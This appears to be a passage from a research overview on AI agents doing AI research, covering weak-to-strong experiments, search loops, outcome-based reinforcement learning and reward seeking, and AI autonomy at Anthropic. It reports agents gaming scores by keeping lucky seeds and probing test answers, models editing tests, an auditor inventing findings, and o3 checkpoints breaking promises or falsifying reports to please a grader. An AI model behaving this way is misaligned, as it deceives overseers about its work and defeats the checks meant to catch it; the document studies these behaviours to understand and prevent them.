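In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the version used by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a small model labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train a larger model, the student, using those labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

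(student's result − weak model's result) / (student's result with correct labels − weak model's result).

For example, if the weak model were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of model calls and computing. Each agent proposed its own methods, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, corrected the labels, trained the student on them, and then used the trained student to improve the estimates.

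The comparison favours the agents because the people only tuned existing methods and spent far fewer hours. The agents also had unlimited submissions, which made reward hacking worse. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after some retuning, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking for the larger model's preferences, and they suspect it didn't produce a clear enough signal.

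People also helped guide the work by giving each agent a different, loosely described research direction at the start. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who found that starting from human ideas didn't help their agents, gave them a broader task in August 2026. The agents had to train small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, wrote up a new method before seeing how it performed, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

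The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%.

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods reduced general ability somewhat. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

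For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%.

However, the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, and a researcher could have discovered this with a single test run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that many rounds of testing help than that agents have better ideas. Most of the agents' methods followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of the methods trained the model on its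 own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique.

Another test was closer to the work of building a new model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could change only the training data. The best version it produced scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more promising for production use than the Sonnet 4.0 result, but the agent had been optimising for the same audit.

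### Working without a score

The agents that scored 2 and 1 out of 6 on questions from two unpublished papers had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a question and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further credits for running experiments. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

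The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers' original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

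The two agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started again with a subagent that had no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, so they weren't short of money. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen solution properly or writing the paper.

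The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The result may already be out of date, since Opus 4.8 did not beat the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests but the later Opus 5.5 did. However, the problems in those tests had scores.

A search loop would have needed an evaluator to attempt these questions. AI reviewers might serve as the evaluator, but both papers were poor, so we can't tell from the study whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper. A harness could at least force a fresh start after five rejections.

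Agents have also had little success so far when they choose the problem themselves. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system with an autonomous mode in which one agent picks an open problem and writes a program to check solutions. Other agents then look for flaws in that program, search for a better solution and verify the result. Three runs cost $27 in total, and all three only matched the existing record. (In two of them, Ganesan had named the table of records to choose from.)

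In the first run, the auditing agent found that the record to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery. In the second, the agent that wrote the evaluator reversed the direction of the score, and none of the automated checks detected the error. A record-breaking solution would have scored worse than the program it came from.

### Combining agents with search loops

Infinity Machine did better when Ganesan chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. Its harness is a search loop, but an agent produces each candidate and can spend up to an hour writing and running code. In six days, Infinity Machine improved on four published results in quantum information, at a cost of about $180 in model use.

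One of these was a circuit for preparing a state used in quantum error correction. The best published circuit with 44 gates needed eight successive steps. In the first session, all four agents returned it unchanged. In the second, one agent wrote its own fast search program, with a less restrictive measure of how close a circuit was to working. The program tested about five million circuits per second on each processor core and found one with 44 gates and six steps within a minute. The agent's contribution was the redesigned search, which ran as ordinary code.

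The same system redesigned a small circuit for the matrix multiplications used in AI. Over nine agent runs costing $11, it cut the simulated energy per operation by 78%. The agents measured the circuit's power use, found that most of it went to storing and moving data, and reorganised the circuit to do less of both.

On a task closer to AI research, training a language model of at most 20 million parameters, the system closed 24% of the gap to GPT-2's performance. In the first session, it only adjusted the training recipe and the way layers combined their outputs. In the second, it found a better design by reusing four blocks of the network twice, but only after Ganesan replaced the list of strategies that the harness assigned to agents. Ganesan says such manual changes were decisive for several results. The system's one tested attempt to improve its own instructions failed because it doubled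 the cost for a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, put the agent in charge of the loop. One persistent agent runs a search loop for a few candidates at a time, examines the results and can rewrite the loop before continuing. It can change how the loop selects programs, what it tells the short-lived workers that write them, and how it diagnoses failures. It can't change the official evaluator or the limit of 100 candidates. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, using the same main model and the same limit:

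| Type of task | Number of tasks | Organon's result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests from ALE-Bench | 10 | Best on all ten, with a mean score of 2,479 against 2,056 for EvoX, the next best |
| Kernels | 4 | Best on three |
| Mathematical constructions | 3 | Best on one |
| Computing systems | 4 | Best on three, by about 1% or less, and tied on one |

The agent did some useful debugging. On one kernel task, its first eight candidates brought no improvement. The agent traced seven of the failures to a rule about where a program could import a software library, and a later candidate ran 16 times as fast as the original. Organon's final speedup was 18.7 times, but the three rival systems also reached 16 to 17 times on this task. The diagnosis may have helped, but there were other ways to reach a similar speedup.

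The freedom to rewrite the loop also created new faults. In one programming contest, the agent accidentally reversed the rule for keeping programs, so the loop kept the five weakest. The agent later corrected the rule and restored a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from that program. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so their results don't show which ones produced the gains.

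### Could a search loop have done the same?

The answers in the right-hand column of this table are judgements, since most of the studies did not test the question directly.

| Work | What people fixed in advance | Could a search loop have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Problem, models, data, score and rough directions | Possibly, but each training run took up to two hours, so failures that nobody diagnosed would have been expensive |
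| Ten alignment failures | Benchmarks, models, training budget and rules against cheating | Probably much of it, since most methods were known and the harness already started a fresh session each round |
| Two open-ended papers | Question, deadline, budget and required form | No, because there was no score, and the agents failed too |
| Infinity Machine's quantum circuit | Problem, evaluator, starting circuit and notes | Perhaps, if a single model call could have produced the same search program |
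| Organon's contest programs | Evaluator, starting program and number of candidates | In part, since the fixed loops improved most of the same programs by less |

Freedom to investigate seems most useful when a low score has several possible causes. While developing their agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that evolutionary search could abandon a good idea because an unsuitable setting had made training unstable. An agent could read the training log, correct the setting and run the experiment again. They also found that agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they then had to put every idea through full training. Without one, agents first ran a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea.

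The researchers made these observations during development and did not confirm them at full scale. A search loop could use some of the same information if its harness included training logs in the prompt. But the harness's designer would have to predict which evidence the model needed, whereas an agent can run a new test to get it. This favours task-bounded agents over single model calls, but it doesn't establish that an agent has to persist between rounds, since the agents in the August study started afresh each time.

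Few studies compare agents and loops at equal cost, so it is hard to say how much this freedom achieves for the money. Ahmed and colleagues gave every system 100 candidates, but that limit does not count the tokens Organon's agent used to analyse results and rewrite the loop. On some contest tasks, Organon also ran candidates on a few cases and had workers repair them before official scoring. *FML-bench* (2026) gives six research systems, including autoresearch and OpenEvolve, the same model and 100 steps each, which equalises the number of steps but not the cost. Xu and colleagues point out that CORAL limits running time but does not count tokens. Ganesan made no comparisons at equal computing power.

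Where researchers have measured token use, giving agents more control has sometimes increased it. Ai and colleagues report that EvoTrias, where software directs most of the search, used about 64% fewer tokens than CORAL with four agents, though both systems use coding agents. A direct test on the weak-to-strong problem would give a plain search loop the same $18,000, starting methods and access to the score as the agents had, then try the winning methods from both on data that neither had used.

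## Does rewarding successful research turn a model into an agent?

Freedom to investigate helps only if a model has the skill to use it, and developers now teach much of that skill through outcome-based reinforcement learning. This training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a highly scored final result, without judging the steps. Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to become more driven as training makes them more effective. If they are right, developers might be unable to train a good research tool without also training it to pursue goals, even if the harness only ever uses it as a service.

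This training is now a large part of building a language model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it covers about a million environments, which are tasks with their own tools and scoring. The paper also reports that, on balance, this training uses more computing power than the original training on text. Some environments are research tasks. For example, *Feynman-0 Flash* (BenchFlow, 2026) describes a model that learned from research problems written by physicists.

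### One score for twenty choices

Suppose a model has to make a small language model train faster. It makes twenty choices, such as reading the code, timing each part, changing how the data loads and repeating a test that had already passed. A program then times the result and gives a single score, which is 1 if training is at least five seconds faster and 0 otherwise.

Let τ be the whole sequence of choices and observations, R(τ) the final score and θ the model's parameters. The aim of the training is to maximise

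J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

the average score over all the attempts that a model with those parameters might make. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the training program samples some attempts and moves the parameters in the direction

(R(τ) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to choice aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change to the parameters that would make that choice more likely. The score multiplies the whole sum over all twenty choices, so every choice gets the same weight.

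The baseline b is a typical score for the task. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times and b is the average score. If two of eight attempts succeed, b is 0.25. Every choice in a successful attempt then gets a weight of 0.75 and every choice in a failed one gets −0.25, before the rescaling that GRPO usually applies. So the needless test becomes more likely, along with the change that saved the time.

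Repetition corrects some of these mistakes. If the needless test appears in all eight attempts, the pushes from the two successes (2 × 0.75) cancel those from the six failures (6 × 0.25). But if it appears in both successes and only two of the failures, it gets a net push of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Training reinforces a choice whenever it is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, whether it saved time, tampered with the timer or just tended to occur alongside other choices that worked.

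*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe this effect, in which training can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. When Soubki and colleagues applied their version to language models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

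### Skill, persistence and reward seeking

People who say that this training "makes a model agentic" may mean any of three things, which have different consequences for automated research.

| What the model acquires | Behaviour on the speed-up task | How to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at multi-step work | Traces a crash to its cause over 30 steps | Asked a single question, it answers and stops |
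| A habit of pursuing the assigned goal | Works around a locked file to finish the job | Given another task, it drops the first and pursues the new one just as hard |
| Reward seeking that carries over to other tasks | Works out what the timer measures and writes code to suit it | When its beliefs about the grader change, its behaviour changes too, even against its users' wishes |

A search loop needs only a model's research skill. A habit of pursuing the assigned goal makes a model more useful as a task-bounded agent, but can also lead it to ignore restrictions. Seeking reward from the grader is a greater problem for research, because experiments are meant to find out what is true and the grader may be wrong about that.

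Even a reward seeker need not have an aim that lasts for months. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic case as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode, the attempt being scored. Such a model has no obvious reason to care about the next project. But *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds this motivation plausible should also take several similar ones seriously. For example, a model might seek high scores to avoid being modified, and that aim would outlast the episode.

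Training on bounded exercises can improve a model's skill a great deal. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in them. Their first two scoring methods failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and mixed in harmless targets to discourage false accusations. The auditor came to match the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall, and its skill carried over to a different harness with harder targets. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a transferable research skill.

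A small amount of reinforcement learning may do little to improve a model's skill. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined short runs on mathematics problems and found that the features of the model's internal activity that grew with reward mostly concerned paragraph breaks, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Accuracy rose strongly when the grader required a particular answer format, but only modestly when it accepted any format. We can therefore infer little about how agentic a model is just from knowing that its developer used reinforcement learning.

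### Why reward need not become the goal

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that people shouldn't assume a model trained with rewards will want reward. In the formula above, R is a multiplier the training program uses to change the parameters, not something the model receives. Training strengthens the computations that led to successful choices, and those computations may deal with the code, the data and the running time without representing a score.

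Rewarding a model is similar to selective breeding, which can strengthen a trait without creating a desire for it. A farmer who keeps only the seeds of the sweetest melons will get sweeter melons. According to Turner, a model becomes a reward seeker only if it sometimes reasons about reward during training and training strengthens this reasoning because it leads to better scores.

An experiment with a video game supports part of this. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The program had acquired a goal that was neither the intended one nor reward itself. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that such unintended goal-directed behaviour is common in unfamiliar environments. Turner's argument therefore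 offers limited reassurance, because a model can acquire an unwanted goal without seeking reward.

The argument also doesn't establish how often training produces reward seeking. A reward seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so researchers can't tell the two apart using ordinary test scores.

### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

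Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They worked with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, from one run of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had aimed this run at capabilities and had not yet given the model safety training. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional world where OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
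2. They fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task, without showing them the documents, and measure whose preference each copy follows.

The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, so the copies have no example to imitate. The opposing preferences also matter because, in earlier trials, models that had learned about only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it.

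In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that only had a strong habit of finishing its task would have broken the promise about equally often in both columns. The late checkpoint kept the promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task finished. Its behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader much more than the early checkpoint's did. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

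Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models' preference for the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law grew during training. When the researchers set two of the other three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents' contents.

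The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the broken-promise task, but mixed on two other sets, including one of more realistic agentic coding. All the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. These results don't show how a released model behaves after safety training, or whether a model would pursue a high score through a research project lasting weeks.

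A second experiment used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues swapped the models' beliefs about the grader, an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its coding style toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. The version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was only 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests, though to very different degrees.

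These results are consistent with Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal, since the early checkpoint focused much less on the grader and the cheating version of Kimi showed only a small shift. But they are strong evidence against assuming that reward won't become the goal. They also fit the mechanism he described, in which training can strengthen a model's existing reasoning about its grader whenever that reasoning leads to a better score. In tests designed to bring out such reasoning, the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts.

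### When varied training favours reward seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to quantify this process in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy mathematical model to examine when those pressures would favour reward seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge.

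A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection AI, gives a rule for how a behaviour changes during training:

Δθ = k × π × A.

Here θ controls how often the behaviour appears, π is its current share of attempts, A is its average advantage in reward, and k depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that never appears can't become more common, however useful it would be. While a behaviour is rare, π rises roughly in proportion to e^θ. The time it takes to become common is therefore about 1/(k × A × π₀), where π₀ is its starting share, so a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

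Now suppose that training is spread evenly over N unrelated environments. Each has its own shortcut, which starts with a share πₛ. Reasoning about the grader starts with a much smaller share, π_g, but gives the same advantage everywhere. Each shortcut gets practice in only one environment out of N, so it needs N times as much total training to become common. Reasoning about the grader gets practice in all of them, so it becomes common first if

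N > πₛ / π_g.

If the shortcuts initially appear in 1 in 100 attempts and reasoning about the grader in 1 in 100,000, reasoning about the grader dominates once there are more than 1,000 environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar boundary. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

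Even with a million environments, the effective number to compare with this threshold is much smaller, because many of them are variations on the same few kinds of task. The calculation also omits honest strategies that work everywhere, such as measuring before making changes. These start out far more common than reasoning about graders, and varied training favours them too. Reward seeking has an advantage over doing the task well only where the grader rewards something different, or where the instructions are so vague that guessing what the grader checks helps.

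Research tasks often have both problems, because a good result is hard to specify and harder to score. A developer who wants broad research skill therefore has good reason to vary the training, but also has to make the graders accurate. The Beam team found that its equation for reward predicted the gains in 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. If similar methods work for reward seeking, developers could estimate its growth before a large run begins.

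### Training skill in other ways

The most obvious alternative is imitation, in which developers fine-tune a model on records of good research so that it learns to predict what a skilled researcher did next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an imitator can never do better than its training data, while reinforcement learning can discover strategies that nobody has demonstrated. This somewhat overstates the limit, because a model that learns from the best work of many people may outperform most of them. But imitation gives a model no direct way to find out whether an unrecorded approach would work better.

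Imitation may still provide most of the skill. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, estimates that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning before reinforcement learning brings a model 80% of the way to its final state, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's account of a podcast conversation about self-improving AI. He says reinforcement learning is so effective because it uses only whether the answer was right, whereas imitation trains the model to match every token of an example, including the unimportant ones.

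A model trained by imitation may still have goals, because the people in the records were pursuing goals. The examples can also come from another model. Lambert describes a recent method in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each field, then use all the specialists to train a single student model. The student could acquire a specialist's reward seeking along with its skill.

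Developers can also train a model to predict the results of experiments, as Mule and colleagues did with pairs of research ideas. Such a model gets feedback on its forecasts but doesn't influence the experiments, so training gives it no practice in directing a project.

A fourth method keeps reinforcement learning but limits how far ahead reward reaches. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the choice at step t because of anything that happens later, so its training signal is

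rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. MONA replaces this with

rₜ + approvalₜ,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks like a good idea for the long run. In the speed-up task, the model would get credit for timing the program first because the overseer considers that sensible, and the final score would have no effect on that choice.

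In one environment used to test MONA, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the final reward depends on passing the tests, ordinary training can teach the model to write easy ones, because the reward for passing also reinforces how it wrote the tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on whether the overseer thinks they are good, so the model gets no credit for making the next step easier.

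MONA removes the direct incentive for plans that the overseer can't follow, but it also removes the reward for good plans that the overseer can't recognise. If an overseer does little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, as most models did on TASTE, training on its approval won't teach a model much about choosing directions. MONA is more promising for steps that an expert can judge immediately, such as setting up a fair comparison.

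Short-term training also may not always produce short-term aims. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worries that a setup designed to give an AI only short-term desires could accidentally give it long-term ones too. A supporter of MONA agrees that this could happen but objects to treating it as the expected outcome.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same problems

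A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and improve the ideas by search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on two problems, training a GPT-2-sized model faster and improving GRPO itself for teaching mathematics to a small model. In both methods, a language model wrote an idea in ordinary words. A fixed system then turned the idea into code, ran the experiment and returned a score.

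The evolutionary search ran for ten rounds. In each round, the harness asked for some new ideas and some that combined earlier successes.

| Problem | Starting program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The mathematics result is the highest of hundreds of scores, so it probably includes some luck, and its small lead over the best student in a Stanford class means little. On the other problem, the search nearly halved the training time but remained far behind competitors in the NanoGPT Speedrun.

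Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas. The average idea improved. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed experiments as zero. But the best idea in each round did not improve on either problem. The model's written reasoning became shorter and its ideas more alike. On the speed problem, 51 of 128 ideas in the first round were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were.

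The model was trained to maximise average reward, whereas a researcher usually needs one excellent result. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.48, while a bold one scores 0.70 a tenth of the time and otherwise crashes and scores 0. The bold idea averages only 0.07, so training discourages it. But a search that tries 50 such ideas and keeps the best has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one that scores 0.70.

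The comparison doesn't establish that evolution is generally better. The search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were much stronger than Qwen3-30B, and showed them earlier results, whereas reinforcement learning always used the same prompt. But reinforcement learning tested more ideas, roughly 10,000 on the mathematics problem and 8,700 on the speed problem, compared with 500 and 800 for each search. A different objective, such as rewarding the best idea in a group, might avoid the loss of variety, although the few remedies Si and colleagues tried did not clearly help.

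The experiment also shows that rewarding research success doesn't have to train a model to act over many steps. Qwen3-30B wrote one idea per attempt and the fixed system did everything else, so the model got no practice in recovering from a failed experiment or deciding what to do next. Si and colleagues didn't test whether it had become a reward seeker, but its ideas visibly shifted toward ones that ran reliably rather than toward longer plans.

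### A trained model inside a search loop

Si and colleagues' search did not change any model's parameters, but developers had already trained the models it called with reinforcement learning. The same is true of most search loops that use current models. Even if the loop is a fixed program with no aim of its own, it may call a model that learned to pursue goals or please graders during that earlier training.

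Some of what the model learned should carry over. A proposer that has practised debugging will write better code even when the harness allows it only one answer. Reward seeking could carry over too, since the prompt often contains scores and sometimes describes the evaluator. It would be hard to notice, because a proposer's assigned job is to raise the score. It would show only when a proposal could raise the score without serving the score's purpose.

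Even then, cheating wouldn't prove that the proposer was seeking reward. While developing their system, Si and colleagues repeatedly found that models had changed the network so that it could access the tokens it was supposed to predict. A reward seeker might do this deliberately, but an ordinary mistake could have the same effect, and a search loop would keep the change because it scored well. An investigator therefore has to examine proposals before the loop selects any of them.

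| Experiment | Result if agency carried over | Result if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Give two copies of the proposer opposite beliefs about what the evaluator rewards and what the developers want | First-round proposals follow the evaluator | Proposals differ little, although both copies remember the documents |
| Put a loophole in the evaluator and compare early and late checkpoints with similar coding skill | The late checkpoint proposes more exploits before selection | Both propose exploits equally often |
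| Remove scores and details of the evaluator from the prompt | Exploits become rarer | Exploits continue at the same rate, as ordinary errors would |
| Remove comments and unused code from each program before the next call sees it | Later calls abandon a plan that earlier ones had been following | Later calls carry on much as before |

The first three experiments test for reward seeking within a single call, and the last looks for an aim that lasts across calls. In a basic loop, a plan could persist only in the stored programs. A drop in performance after removing comments from those programs wouldn't be enough to show such an aim, because useful comments can also help an honest proposer. The investigator would need to find a pattern of changes that the measured results didn't justify, such as repeated edits that lowered the current score but prepared for a later exploit.

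These experiments can need fairly little compute, because the investigator can classify proposals without training a model to test each one. If the early checkpoint proposes an exploit 2% of the time and the late one 6%, about 400 proposals from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks, so a proposer might ignore the evaluator's supposed preference because it didn't recall the new belief. Some models also recognised a choice between a grader and a user as a test, and chose the user for that reason. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't be enough to explain the result. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in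 about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Even if a proposer sought reward within each call and nothing more, the loop would not be a persistent research agent. The proposer would be an unreliable component, which developers could restrict with hidden tests and a separate critic. A plan that persisted across calls would be more serious, because stopping each call on time would no longer stop the plan.

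## How much autonomy do AI systems have in research inside AI companies?

AI companies mostly use their models as task-bounded agents. A person sets a goal, an agent works on it for minutes or hours, and a person decides what happens next. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, where practice changed a lot in 2026.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over

According to Anthropic's June 2026 account, its staff at first copied snippets of code from a chatbot into their text editors. Later, agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Engineers still set the goal but no longer have to specify the method.

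In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic's next-step test gives some reason for this. When the researcher's own next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

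Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divide the work in a similar way. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the field well.

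Anthropic also has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs before it enters the codebase. The company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Human review has still become a bottleneck, because agents write code faster than people can read it.

### Why code output overstates progress

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes:

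| Period in 2026 | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Staff produce 4 times as much with AI | Median guess in a poll of 130 research staff |
| May | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Lines in production that software could attribute to Claude |
| April to June | 8 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Lines merged |
| July to September | Over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Code contributions |
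| September | Claude wrote over 90% of code | Code contributions |

The last two rows come from an October securities filing, as reported by Infobae. The filing and the June account may use different methods to count code, which could explain part of the jump from 8 to 45. Neither number is a good estimate of how much faster research is going.

Lines of code measure quantity, and an agent may use more lines than an engineer would for the same job. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because no one was going to spend four years on them.

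Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, points out that if the non-coding parts of research are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, she could finish twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code output therefore suggests that each project now uses more code.

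Asking staff how much faster they work also has problems. Anthropic believes the true productivity gain in March was somewhat below the median estimate of 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

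Controlled experiments have become harder to run as well. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial of AI coding tools gave an unreliable estimate, because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who refused were probably those who gained most from the tools. Participants who used several agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken.

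### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes closer to measuring autonomy than counts of output do, because it is based on how each task was done.

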